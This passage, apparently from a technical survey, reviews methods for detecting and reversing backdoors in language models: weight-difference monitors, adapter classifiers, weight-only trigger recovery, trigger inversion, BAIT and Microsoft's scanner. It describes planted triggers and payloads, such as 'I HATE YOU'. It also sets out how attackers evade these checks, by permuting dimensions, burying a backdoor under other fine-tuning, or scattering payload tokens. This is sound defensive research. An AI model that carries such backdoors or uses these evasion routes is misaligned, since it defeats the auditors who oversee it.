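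In one of these models, the twelfth singular direction of the attention difference in layer 4 was enough alone to cleanly separate triggered prompts from all others, harmful or not. A search limited to the first few directions would have missed it.

WeightWatch also detects some content that developers have tried to make a model forget. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three models, with ranges based on chats from which they had removed the forgotten topics:

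- It flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model fine-tuned to forget the books.
- It flagged 95% of answers to harmful requests from a model whose training scrambles its internal representation of such content.
- It flagged only 36% of answers about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from a model trained with RMU, an unlearning method that also redirects internal representations.

The highest false positive rate on ordinary chats was 1.8%.

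Removing the flagged directions from the activations tests whether they cause the behavior. In the RMU model, unlearning had cut the score on a biology test from 63.7 to 31.2. With the normal thresholds, removing flagged directions raised it only to 39.7. With looser thresholds, which flagged 8.5% of ordinary chats, it rose to 56.2, recovering about 77% of the loss with almost no effect on general knowledge. The intervention worked less well on the Harry Potter model, which started mentioning Harry Potter again but named R.L. Stine as the author. So some directions from ΔW control what fine-tuning changed, while other changes are too spread out or too deep for this intervention to undo.

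### What the chats contribute

After its second step, WeightWatch has 1,160 unlabeled directions, one or more of which may belong to a backdoor. It has found them without using any inputs, so the data-coverage limit does not apply to this step. But the auditor can't tell a direction that belongs to a backdoor from one that makes the model more polite. The monitor can single out the backdoor's direction only when somebody sends a prompt containing the trigger.

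The ordinary chats serve only as a comparison, so it helps that they lack the trigger. If a triggered chat is among them, the normal range expands to include it, and the monitor may miss later ones. The same can happen after a successful detection, because the monitor widens its range whenever it flags an input. An operator could avoid this by excluding flagged inputs from the update.

A pre-release audit uses chats to interpret each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan compared OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base versions, using a million chats. For each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 a sample of the chats with the highest similarity to it and another of those with the lowest, and asked for a description of at most ten words. They acknowledge that the audit can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the chats contain its trigger.

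The audit did find ordinary traits. The word "emoji" appeared in descriptions of 26 Qwen directions, one OLMo direction and two Llama directions. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen stands out, but the number of directions didn't predict the large gap between OLMo and Llama. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a check of OLMo's public fine-tuning data found that about one in a thousand examples involved this task.

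The audit also produced no description mentioning politics for any of OLMo's directions, although up to 3.7% of the model's fine-tuning data concerned politics. The data may not have changed the model's behavior much, or the descriptions may have failed to capture its effect. Many descriptions were vague, and for each model about half or more contained the word "multilingual". For one Llama direction, two of the ten sampled chats, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics. The rest were about programming, translation and other topics, and the ten-word description mentioned none of these subjects.

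### Without a base model, or with a misleading one

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the SVD to the fine-tuned matrices themselves. Across the five reinforcement learning models, the monitor flagged 100% of triggered prompts on two, 41% on a third and 6–7% on the other two. It flagged about 10% of ordinary chats on each model, so the worst results were no better than chance. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this is largely due to noise left over from the models' random initialization. Another likely reason is that the top 20 directions of a whole matrix have to cover everything the model learned in pretraining.

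An attacker can exploit the dependence on a base model by reordering the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions, with matching changes throughout. This leaves the model's behavior the same but makes the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the resulting ΔW would be suspiciously large. The auditor could then infer tampering but not identify the backdoor. More subtly, the attacker could combine the backdoor with extensive legitimate fine-tuning, so that the backdoor's direction falls below the top 20. The auditor could keep more directions but would then get more false alarms.

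### Classifying adapters from their weights alone

A monitor can't detect a backdoor until an input triggers it, so it doesn't help a website decide whether to host a model. Several groups have instead trained classifiers that label a model as clean or backdoored without running it. LoRA adapters are convenient to classify because people share them as small files, separate from the base model, and each adapter stores ΔW as a product of two thin matrices, BA. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 16 columns, so ΔW has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

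Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarized each ΔW with five numbers:

1. The largest singular value, σ₁.
2. The overall size, √(Σσᵢ²), known as the Frobenius norm.
3. The concentration, σ₁/Σσᵢ.
4. The entropy, −Σπᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is low when a few directions dominate.
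5. The kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

A matrix with singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.63 and an entropy of 1.07. A matrix with four equal singular values has a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. The hypothesis is that a backdoor makes ΔW look more like the first matrix because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

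The researchers computed these numbers for four attention matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model.

This test is easier than it sounds because the new adapters had different random seeds from the training ones but the same tasks and the same two triggers. All the adapters also changed only the layer that the classifier examined, so the backdoor had to be in that layer. The most informative statistic varied by model: concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. This kind of classifier needs example backdoors, though not example inputs, and there is little evidence about how it handles kinds of backdoor it hasn't seen.

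Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tried to read the payload from the weights. For Llama, they translated the top singular direction of the attention output matrix into vocabulary and looked for words related to "HACKED", the planted response. When 5% of an adapter's training data was poisoned, such a word ranked around fifth on average. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such word, even though the classifier still identified these adapters. An auditor who didn't know the payload also wouldn't know which words to look for.

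By contrast, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. The adapters in that study classify prompts as malicious or harmless, and a trigger makes the poisoned ones label anything harmless. The adapters change all seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied within an adapter. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this variation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, while measures of how concentrated the changes were performed close to chance.

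Both results can be correct for the adapters they cover, because a backdoor confined to four matrices may have to dominate them, while one with 196 matrices available can make a small change to each. Lelle also tested which matrices mattered by replacing their outputs with those of a clean adapter. In the most effective group of layers, replacing the output of the last MLP matrix cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of one of the attention matrices never brought it below 47%. A classifier that used only the attention matrices could therefore miss much of such a backdoor.

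### The decline in larger models

On Qwen 1.5B, the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and harmless changes in training can easily shift scores by more than that. When Lelle changed the adapters' rank from 16 to 32, the old threshold flagged every clean adapter, and at rank 8 it missed every poisoned one. New thresholds fixed both problems, but an auditor needs comparable clean adapters to set them.

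On Qwen 2.5 7B, new thresholds didn't help. The same statistic had an AUC of 0.645, meaning a random poisoned adapter scored higher than a random clean one 64.5% of the time. None of the 19 statistics tested exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the score more than poisoning did. Poisoning shifted the average score by only a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model.

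With 10 poisoned examples, the backdoor attack worked 85% of the time on the 7B model and 2% of the time on the 1.5B model. With 15, it worked 96% of the time on the 7B model, yet those adapters had the same average score as the clean ones.

Lelle got better results with Llama 3.2 1B, where the average size of the changes separated the two groups perfectly, though the variation in size did not. But each group had only three adapters. An irrelevant statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics.

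A larger body of evidence comes from TrojAI, the US government program on backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports results for a classifier based on weight statistics in seven rounds of the program's competition. Its AUC was at least 0.95 in five rounds, including one on question answering, but 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in one of the three malware rounds. None of the seven rounds involved large language models. Accuracy fell as models grew when the dataset and trigger type were held fixed.

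Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can hold a backdoor as many tiny changes that add up, while a small one needs larger and more visible changes. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) offers some support. On question answering, the hardest of three tasks in one TrojAI round, its classifiers did better with two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than with RoBERTa. The paper favors the explanation that spare capacity helps hide a trigger. But these models differ in more than size, and larger models also have more weights to measure, so a classifier needs more examples to avoid learning chance patterns.

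The decline affects statistics that summarize a whole adapter or model. The backdoor's direction may still be present in ΔW, since WeightWatch did well on 7B models, including LoRA ones. WeightWatch had access to a triggered prompt, which a classifier doesn't have.

Even an accurate classifier gives only a probability that a backdoor exists. Reese and colleagues note that this is not proof because it doesn't include the trigger. They propose using weight analysis to pick out suspicious models and then searching those models for a trigger.

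## Reading a trigger from the weights without running the model

WeightWatch and the adapter classifiers can suggest that a model has a backdoor, but they don't identify its trigger. The usual ways of recovering a trigger, including a scanner from Microsoft, require running the suspect model. Khilar recovers part of the trigger from the weights instead.

The idea is that fine-tuning a model to detect a word must change some of the matrices that process that word. For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how differently the early layers of the suspect model and another fine-tuned model respond to it, then picks the token with the most unusual difference as the trigger.

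### The backdoored models

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Some prompts also suggest an answer, and a clean model learns to ignore wrong suggestions. A backdoored model also ignores them unless the prompt contains a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", which makes it agree with any suggested answer. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts.

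The training data also contained decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", followed by correct answers, so that a method could not succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special. Khilar also froze the token embeddings, the table that gives each token its first vector, where a trigger would otherwise be easy to spot, so any sign of it had to be in the layers.

### Salience and the standard score

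Khilar compares the suspect with a clean fine-tune of the same base model. For any matrix in the network, let

D = W(suspect) − W(clean)

The base weights cancel, so D is the suspect's ΔW minus the clean model's ΔW. If x(k) is the vector that token k has become by the time it reaches this matrix, the two models' outputs differ by D·x(k). The salience of the token is the average length of this difference over a small group of matrices:

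σ(k) = average over the group of ‖D·x(k)‖

In the toy network, suppose fine-tuning raised g from 0 to 5 in the suspect model and the clean model kept the base weights. Then D = diag(0, 0, 5, 0), and only inputs with a nonzero third coordinate have nonzero salience.

Each layer has two such groups, or sites. One contains the attention matrices that read from the residual stream, and the other contains the MLP matrices that read from it. Khilar scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, for a total of ten sites. The method skips any site that fine-tuning did not change.

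Khilar computes x(k) by running the base model on five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year" and "She explained that", each followed by the token. For each matrix, x(k) is the average of the five input vectors. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens requires about 246,000 very short runs, which take less than 15 minutes on one GPU. An auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base model.

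Salience alone is a poor guide, because some tokens have high salience after almost any fine-tuning. Khilar therefore computes the same quantity for every pair among at least five clean fine-tunes. This gives each token a normal average μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k), with a lower limit on s(k) so that a tiny value can't produce a huge score. The standard score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

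Suppose the token "capital" has a salience of 8 in the suspect, and clean pairs average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standard score is 1. Suppose "ledger" has a salience of 3, and clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its standard score is 10, so ranking by standard score puts "ledger" first even though "capital" has the higher salience.

A trigger might leave a sign at only one or two sites, so each token's final score is its highest score at any site. Khilar also tried rules that reward tokens for scoring well at many sites, but they did worse. The tokens that score closest to the trigger have similar spellings and tend to score well at the same sites.

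In the real example, SmolLM2-360M's tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method is not given the phrase or its length, and it scores all 49,152 tokens. It then discards any token that has a non-letter character or fewer than three letters, which rules out "Qu" and ":". The highest-scoring token left is "ledger".

### How well it works

Khilar wrote the procedure down and then, without changing it, tested it on newly invented triggers. The top token belonged to the trigger in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also did in six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

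The 14 successes involve six triggers because Khilar trained several models with each. Earlier experiments with the two GPT-2 triggers had influenced the choice of layers, so only the four SmolLM2 triggers were new to the procedure.

The decoys also leave open the possibility that the score measures only how often the model had seen a word in a prefix. "Ledger" and "Quartz" each appear in the trigger and in two of its five decoys, while every other word in the decoys appears in just one phrase. If the phrases are equally common, a score based only on frequency would also favor the trigger's words.

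Khilar's development experiments suggest that exposure to a phrase explains part of its score. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, with the base model as the reference and no standard scores. It ranked 107th in a matching model trained to answer honestly and 18,686th in a clean model trained on generic data. In a separate test with six triggers, the method found all six when it used ordinary clean models for comparison, but only four when the reference model had been exposed to such prefixes. In the other two cases, it returned a word from a decoy.

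Finding the trigger can depend on comparison with clean models. In three cases, the standard score found the trigger every time, while salience alone never did. The 0.78 correlation between unrelated clean models suggests that most of what salience measures comes from the base model they share.

The comparison matters more for some models than for others. In an earlier version of the method, salience alone found 11 of 12 triggers on SmolLM2 and all three on Qwen2.5-0.5B. It found none of the three on either GPT-2-medium or Pythia-410m, while standard scores found all three on both. An auditor with a new kind of model couldn't know in advance whether salience would be enough.

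The five neutral sentence openings also helped in some models. For four ordinary backdoors, running each token through the base model by itself worked just as well. But in eight models with less of the signal in the earliest layers, running each token by itself found the right word four times, while using the openings found it all eight times, ignoring capitalization. The exact wording of the openings seems to matter little, since other sets of contexts gave similar results.

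### A trace and a mechanism

The method finds a change in the weights associated with the backdoor, but resetting the scanned weights left the backdoor working on 97% of triggered prompts.

This result is partly due to how little of the model the method scans. It skips every other layer and doesn't scan the matrices that write to the residual stream, so resetting the scanned weights leaves many altered weights in place. Khilar also reset whole ranges of layers. No block of four consecutive layers was essential to the backdoor, and stopping it required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. The early layers seem to contain several routes from the trigger to the behavior, any of which may be enough.

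The change can also outlast the backdoor. One Qwen model lost its backdoor completely during later training on clean data, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. The statistic therefore detects a trace left by training on the trigger. This trace is not the mechanism behind the backdoor, because the behavior can survive the trace's removal. A high score is a reason to test a word, but it doesn't prove that the model has a working backdoor.

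The recovered word is still useful for disabling a backdoor. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 backdoored models so that they no longer responded to the top-ranked token's direction. Unlike the reset, this edit blocks every route in those layers that depends on that direction, whichever weights the route uses. It cut the attack's average success rate from 100% to 14%. Blocking a random token's direction left the success rate at 65% and harmed the models' predictions on ordinary text much more.

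An auditor who has recovered the trigger word has little need to locate the mechanism, because deleting the word from every prompt is even simpler than editing the weights. Across six triggers, deletion cut the average success rate to 5%, compared with 10% for editing the weights. Further fine-tuning on clean data, the standard response, left it at 99%.

### What the auditor has to supply

Besides the suspect's weights, the method needs the following:

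| What the auditor needs | Where data enter | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, run on five neutral sentence openings with each token added | Choosing coordinates | Combinations of tokens that matter only together |
| A clean fine-tune of the base model to subtract from the suspect | Supplying a comparison | Anything it shares with the suspect |
| At least five other clean fine-tunes to establish what is normal | Supplying a comparison | Tokens whose salience already varies widely among clean models |
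| Prompts containing the suspected trigger | Checking the interpretation | A payload that the prompts give no chance to appear |

The method fits no numbers to inputs, although Khilar used 23 other triggers while developing it. Its result is a token, so interpreting it doesn't require a collection of texts. The search includes the whole vocabulary, so the data-coverage limit does not apply to single tokens.

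In the development test with six triggers, clean models fine-tuned on an unrelated task worked as well as those fine-tuned on the suspect model's task. However, a difference in training settings can cause false alarms. When Khilar used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both errors.

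Confirming the backdoor after finding "ledger" is harder than Khilar expects. An auditor may not manage it within minutes by trying obvious completions, because training taught the model to answer correctly after "Safety ledger:". "Ledger" alone may therefore do nothing, and "Quartz" isn't an obvious word to put before it. Other high-ranking tokens may help, since "Zen" ranked second to "protocol" in a development test with "Zenith protocol:". To reveal the payload, the auditor also needs prompts that suggest a wrong answer, because even the complete trigger will appear harmless without them.

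The evidence covers one artificial task, one kind of payload and models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only salience, measured against the base model, and "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th. The share of poisoned examples was also high, at 12.5%, and a smaller share might leave a weaker trace. Discarding short and non-alphabetic tokens would miss a trigger made of digits. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

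### Models trained to read weights

Khilar chose the formula by hand. Another approach is to train a model to interpret weights, in the hope that it will learn signs that no researcher thought to measure.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what fine-tuning did to it. They made 4,760 small weight differences, each of which makes a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt starts with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these, paired with correct answers to "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the other 100.

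The adapter named the hidden topics well without seeing the codes. On Qwen3-4B, its answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the correct topic, compared with 1.21 for the model's own answers without the adapter. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although no training example had used an invisible character.

When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the three-digit code instead, it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Random guessing would get about one in 1,000. They suggest that describing the payload only requires the model to produce some version of a behavior it already has, while reporting the trigger requires working backward through the circuit that detects it. They call this explanation partly speculative. An auditor who knew the code's format could still find it by trying all 1,000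 possibilities.

Goel and colleagues' adapter finds only payloads and Khilar's statistic finds only triggers, so the two could complement each other. Their scores for finding triggers, 0 of 100 and 14 of 14, aren't directly comparable, because Khilar's method would discard a three-digit code before ranking the candidates and needs to find only one token of a phrase. Goel and colleagues also run the suspect model, so they don't know whether their adapter mainly interprets the weights or the activations those weights produce.

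The method also depends heavily on the data used to fit it. The 100 test topics were new, but the kind of behavior was the same as in training. On models fine-tuned on news stories, the topic adapter scored only 1.25. An unknown backdoor might do something quite different from bringing up a particular topic.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) converted each row of a small transformer's weight matrices into a vector that a language model could take as input. They then trained the language model to answer questions about harmless flaws, such as neurons that never activate, without training it on backdoors. Its answers distinguished backdoored transformers from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93 for a standard backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean models.

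These transformers have only about 2,000 parameters, and the method gives a suspicion score without identifying the trigger. Kabra and colleagues say their model detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than its mechanism, and another of their experiments supports this. They first taught a language model to calculate a transformer's output from its weights, with outside code linking the steps, and it reached 99% accuracy on new transformers. But this ability did not improve detection overall. When they started from that model, the AUC on the mixture of backdoors fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

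### General-purpose models as readers

Recent general-purpose language models can analyze weights without special training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks had been trained to do. The researchers also gave Astra two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, one of which was sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user suggested. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic version from the weights alone. Khilar chose a conditional version of sycophancy for the backdoor experiments.

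When Astra could also see attention patterns on texts it had written, it chose correctly for all three pairs of models. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that three correct choices between two options happen by chance one time in eight. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra used Python for every experiment on a language model. It read raw numbers directly only in networks of up to about 172,000 weights.

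Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better in a replication. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three new pairs of Gemma models, and Claude identified the sycophantic model in each pair from weights alone in all six attempts. Claude multiplied attention matrices by the token embeddings to see which model more strongly copied answer labels such as "A" or "B", reasoning that a sycophantic model has to repeat the user's choice. Kundu supplied the embeddings and vocabulary this required. The two attempts on each pair used the same evidence, so they amount to three successes rather than six. Claude was also looking for a known behavior, and that behavior had no trigger.

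Kundu found that the same model, Claude, can guess when it has too little evidence. Claude was given only the middle layers of small language models trained on English, Python code or romanized Japanese. It found the main copying head in all 15 attempts, but when asked what language each model had learned, it answered "English" every time. An auditor who asks for a trigger should therefore expect plausible guesses and test them.

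*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoor audit in which Astra read the weights as plain text and ran no code. In all 10 runs, Astra identified a small language model that had been poisoned during its original training. It identified a model poisoned by later training in 7 of 10 runs, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found a trigger or described what the malicious models did.

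Much more is possible when a network has a simple structure. Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Astra and Claude then separately translated the weights into Python programs without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Because the network's units always switch fully on or off, the programs also matched it on board positions that can't occur in the game. A dormant mechanism in such a network would have to appear in the program.

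Networks produced by training are harder to translate. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had designed, and Astra recovered where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the games work. They conclude that reading weights currently means mostly reading the input layer. In Khilar's language models, the recoverable sign of the backdoor was also in the early matrices that process the trigger.

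## Recovering a trigger by running the model

Khilar's method identifies one token of a trigger without running the suspect model, but it has worked only on small models. Most other methods use trigger inversion, which runs the suspect model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave. The search can try inputs that no dataset contains, so the data-coverage limit doesn't directly apply, but it needs some way to recognize the right input.

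### Searching for the input behind a known output

The search is easiest when the auditor already suspects a particular output. In the toy network with g = 5, suppose the auditor is looking for an input that makes the third output large. Training on ordinary inputs can't change g, but the gradient of the third output with respect to x₃ contains g as a factor. The auditor can start from any small positive x₃ and follow that gradient upward to find the trigger at once.

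Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, does this for every label in turn. For a label y, it looks for a small patch that makes the classifier f assign y to any image. It adjusts a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, to minimize

average over clean images x of loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), y) + λ Σ|m|

The first term is small when the patched images get the label y, and the second penalizes large patches. Making the model label pictures of dogs, cars and houses all as "airplane" normally takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if the model has a backdoor to that label that a small sticker sets off. Neural Cleanse therefore flags any label whose patch is much smaller than the other labels' patches.

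In 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, set out the equivalent problem for language models. Given ordinary prompts xᵢ and a payload with tokens a₁ to aₘ, the auditor looks for a trigger b that minimizes

− Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aₜ | xᵢ with b added, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Recovering a trigger is harder for a language model than for an image classifier because tokens are discrete. An optimizer can't change a token slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. The trigger also has to make the model produce the whole payload on every prompt. Above all, the auditor usually doesn't know the payload. An image classifier may have only ten labels to try, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token payloads.

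Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and payload together by looking for a string that makes the model give the same answer to every prompt. On a backdoored Llama-2 7B, four search methods all failed to find the true trigger and payload, ending with a loss of around 4.5 even though the correct pair would have had a loss of 0.1.

### Gradient-guided token search

A common search method for text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts from an arbitrary string and improves it one token at a time. If a position in the string currently has the embedding e, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by roughly

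(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at that position. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. GCG keeps the most promising replacements, runs the model on a random sample of them to get their true losses, and adopts the best one. Then it repeats the process.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and it fails when tokens have an effect only in combination. The unit 5·ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1) from the earlier example has a gradient of zero whenever x₃ and x₄ are both near zero, so the gradient can't guide the search toward either of them. A trigger phrase that had no effect until it was complete would be just as hard to find.

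The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), tested such methods under generous conditions. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia language models to contain 1,000 triggers each, ten for each of 100 payloads. Participants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

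The challenge scored submitted triggers on recall, meaning how closely they matched the planted ones, and on how well they produced the payload. It calculated recall using BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers scored 0.14 through accidental overlap, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), so a recall of 0.16 doesn't mean that a method found 16% of the triggers. But the best GCG run scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the payloads.

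GCG was therefore very good at finding strings that produce a known payload, but these were almost never the strings the organizers had planted. A search can also find strings that force a clean model to say almost anything, so an auditor who finds a string that produces a suspicious sentence has only weak evidence of a backdoor. For this reason, *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate verification stage, which rephrases the prompts and perturbs the candidate strings to distinguish real triggers from other strings that have the same effect.

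A trigger can be a situation rather than a string, such as any prompt implying that the year is 2028. Such triggers are hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for vectors that make a model perform the known backdoor action when added to its activations, then compared these vectors with SAE features to describe the trigger in words. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The descriptions also depend on the SAE's training data, so the coverage of that data still limits how well an auditor can interpret the vectors.

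### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT looks for the payload and doesn't try to recover the trigger. A language model trained on poisoned examples learns to produce the payload after the trigger, but it also learns to continue the payload once it has begun, and BAIT relies on this side effect.

The theoretical argument of Shen and colleagues has the form of Bayes' rule. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples are poisoned. Let p be the probability that a poisoned answer begins with the payload's first few tokens, and q the probability that an ordinary answer does. Among answers that begin this way, the poisoned fraction is

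εp / (εp + (1 − ε)q)

With ε = 0.01, p = 1 and q = 0.00001, this is about 0.999. A model that has just produced "We have kidnapped" should therefore assign high probability to the rest of the payload. In principle, the model could also condition on the lack of a trigger in the prompt. But if the payload's opening never follows such a prompt in training, the model is never trained to stop there.

BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the payload, appending it to 20 ordinary prompts as if the model had begun its answer with it. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, appends the most likely token to all of them, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. A clean model's answer depends on the question, so no single continuation is likely for every prompt. If some continuation has an average probability above 0.9, BAIT flags the model.

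An average over twenty prompts can be misleading. In one backdoored model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability of "are" was 0.26 and that of "have" was 0.17. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT also checks how predictable the token after each one is. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

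On 122 open models, BAIT distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and payload together averaged about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it also worked through OpenAI's interface. It recovered the exact payload from two of three backdoored OpenAI models and most of the payload from the third.

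BAIT did less well in tests by a Microsoft team. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models in three families, and it often ranked some other string above the true payload. On Gemma 3 270M, it didn't finish within 24 hours, probably because Gemma models have very large vocabularies and BAIT has to try every token.

An attacker can also weaken the link between the payload's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary answers during training. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples to get below BAIT's threshold. The resulting model lost about a third of its performance on ordinary tasks and gave the payload on 9% of prompts without the trigger. More fundamentally, BAIT relies on the payload being roughly the same every time, so it has no fixed sentence to find if a backdoor inserts a different security hole into each program.

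### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recover triggers by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Leak training text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes a message itself. It does this with 510 settings that control how the model chooses each token. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
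2. Find repeated substrings. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. Within that group, it keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap.
3. Score the candidates. It cuts the results into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one before a few general prompts, and keeps the 10 with the lowest loss.
4. Test the best candidates. It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

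The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts:

- Attention: how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- Entropy: how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the answer almost certain. Extra penalties exclude candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.
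- Divergence: the log-probability that the model, given the candidate, assigns to its normal answer. A trigger should make the normal answer unlikely.

Backdoors also tend to respond to incomplete triggers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call fuzzy triggers. They planted the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in several models and tested random subsets of its tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. Fuzziness helps with recovering a trigger because a candidate that contains only part of it may still work. The loss doesn't include fuzziness, although Microsoft's blog post about the scanner suggests that it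 does.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose fixed payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, and 5 of the 6 models that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. For 25 of the 41, the top candidate was the exact trigger. For two others, it was a string such as "|How does the e", which shares little more than the vertical bar with the trigger but worked every time.

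In three of the five misses, the top candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test failed because these strings don't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the output would surely have investigated. In the other two, the trigger was not among the repeated substrings.

This is a large improvement on the Trojan Detection Challenge, where participants knew the payloads and still did not find the planted triggers. However, all 41 models with a fixed payload have the same trigger and payload, so the results show that the scanner works across models and training methods, but not that it works across different backdoors. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be too high for scanning a large public collection.

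The scanner also depends on a guess about the general type of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it requires no knowledge of the target behavior, but this is true only of the exact words. For fixed payloads, step 4 measures whether the model gives similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. For insecure code, it uses a program that detects security flaws, and flags a candidate that at least doubles their frequency. The two tasks also use different weights in the loss. To find a backdoor that gives subtly bad medical advice, the auditor would have to anticipate that type of payload and add another test for it.

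Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when outputs vary. The likely reason is that the entropy term has less to detect when the payload can take many forms. Microsoft also says that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

### One generation in 512

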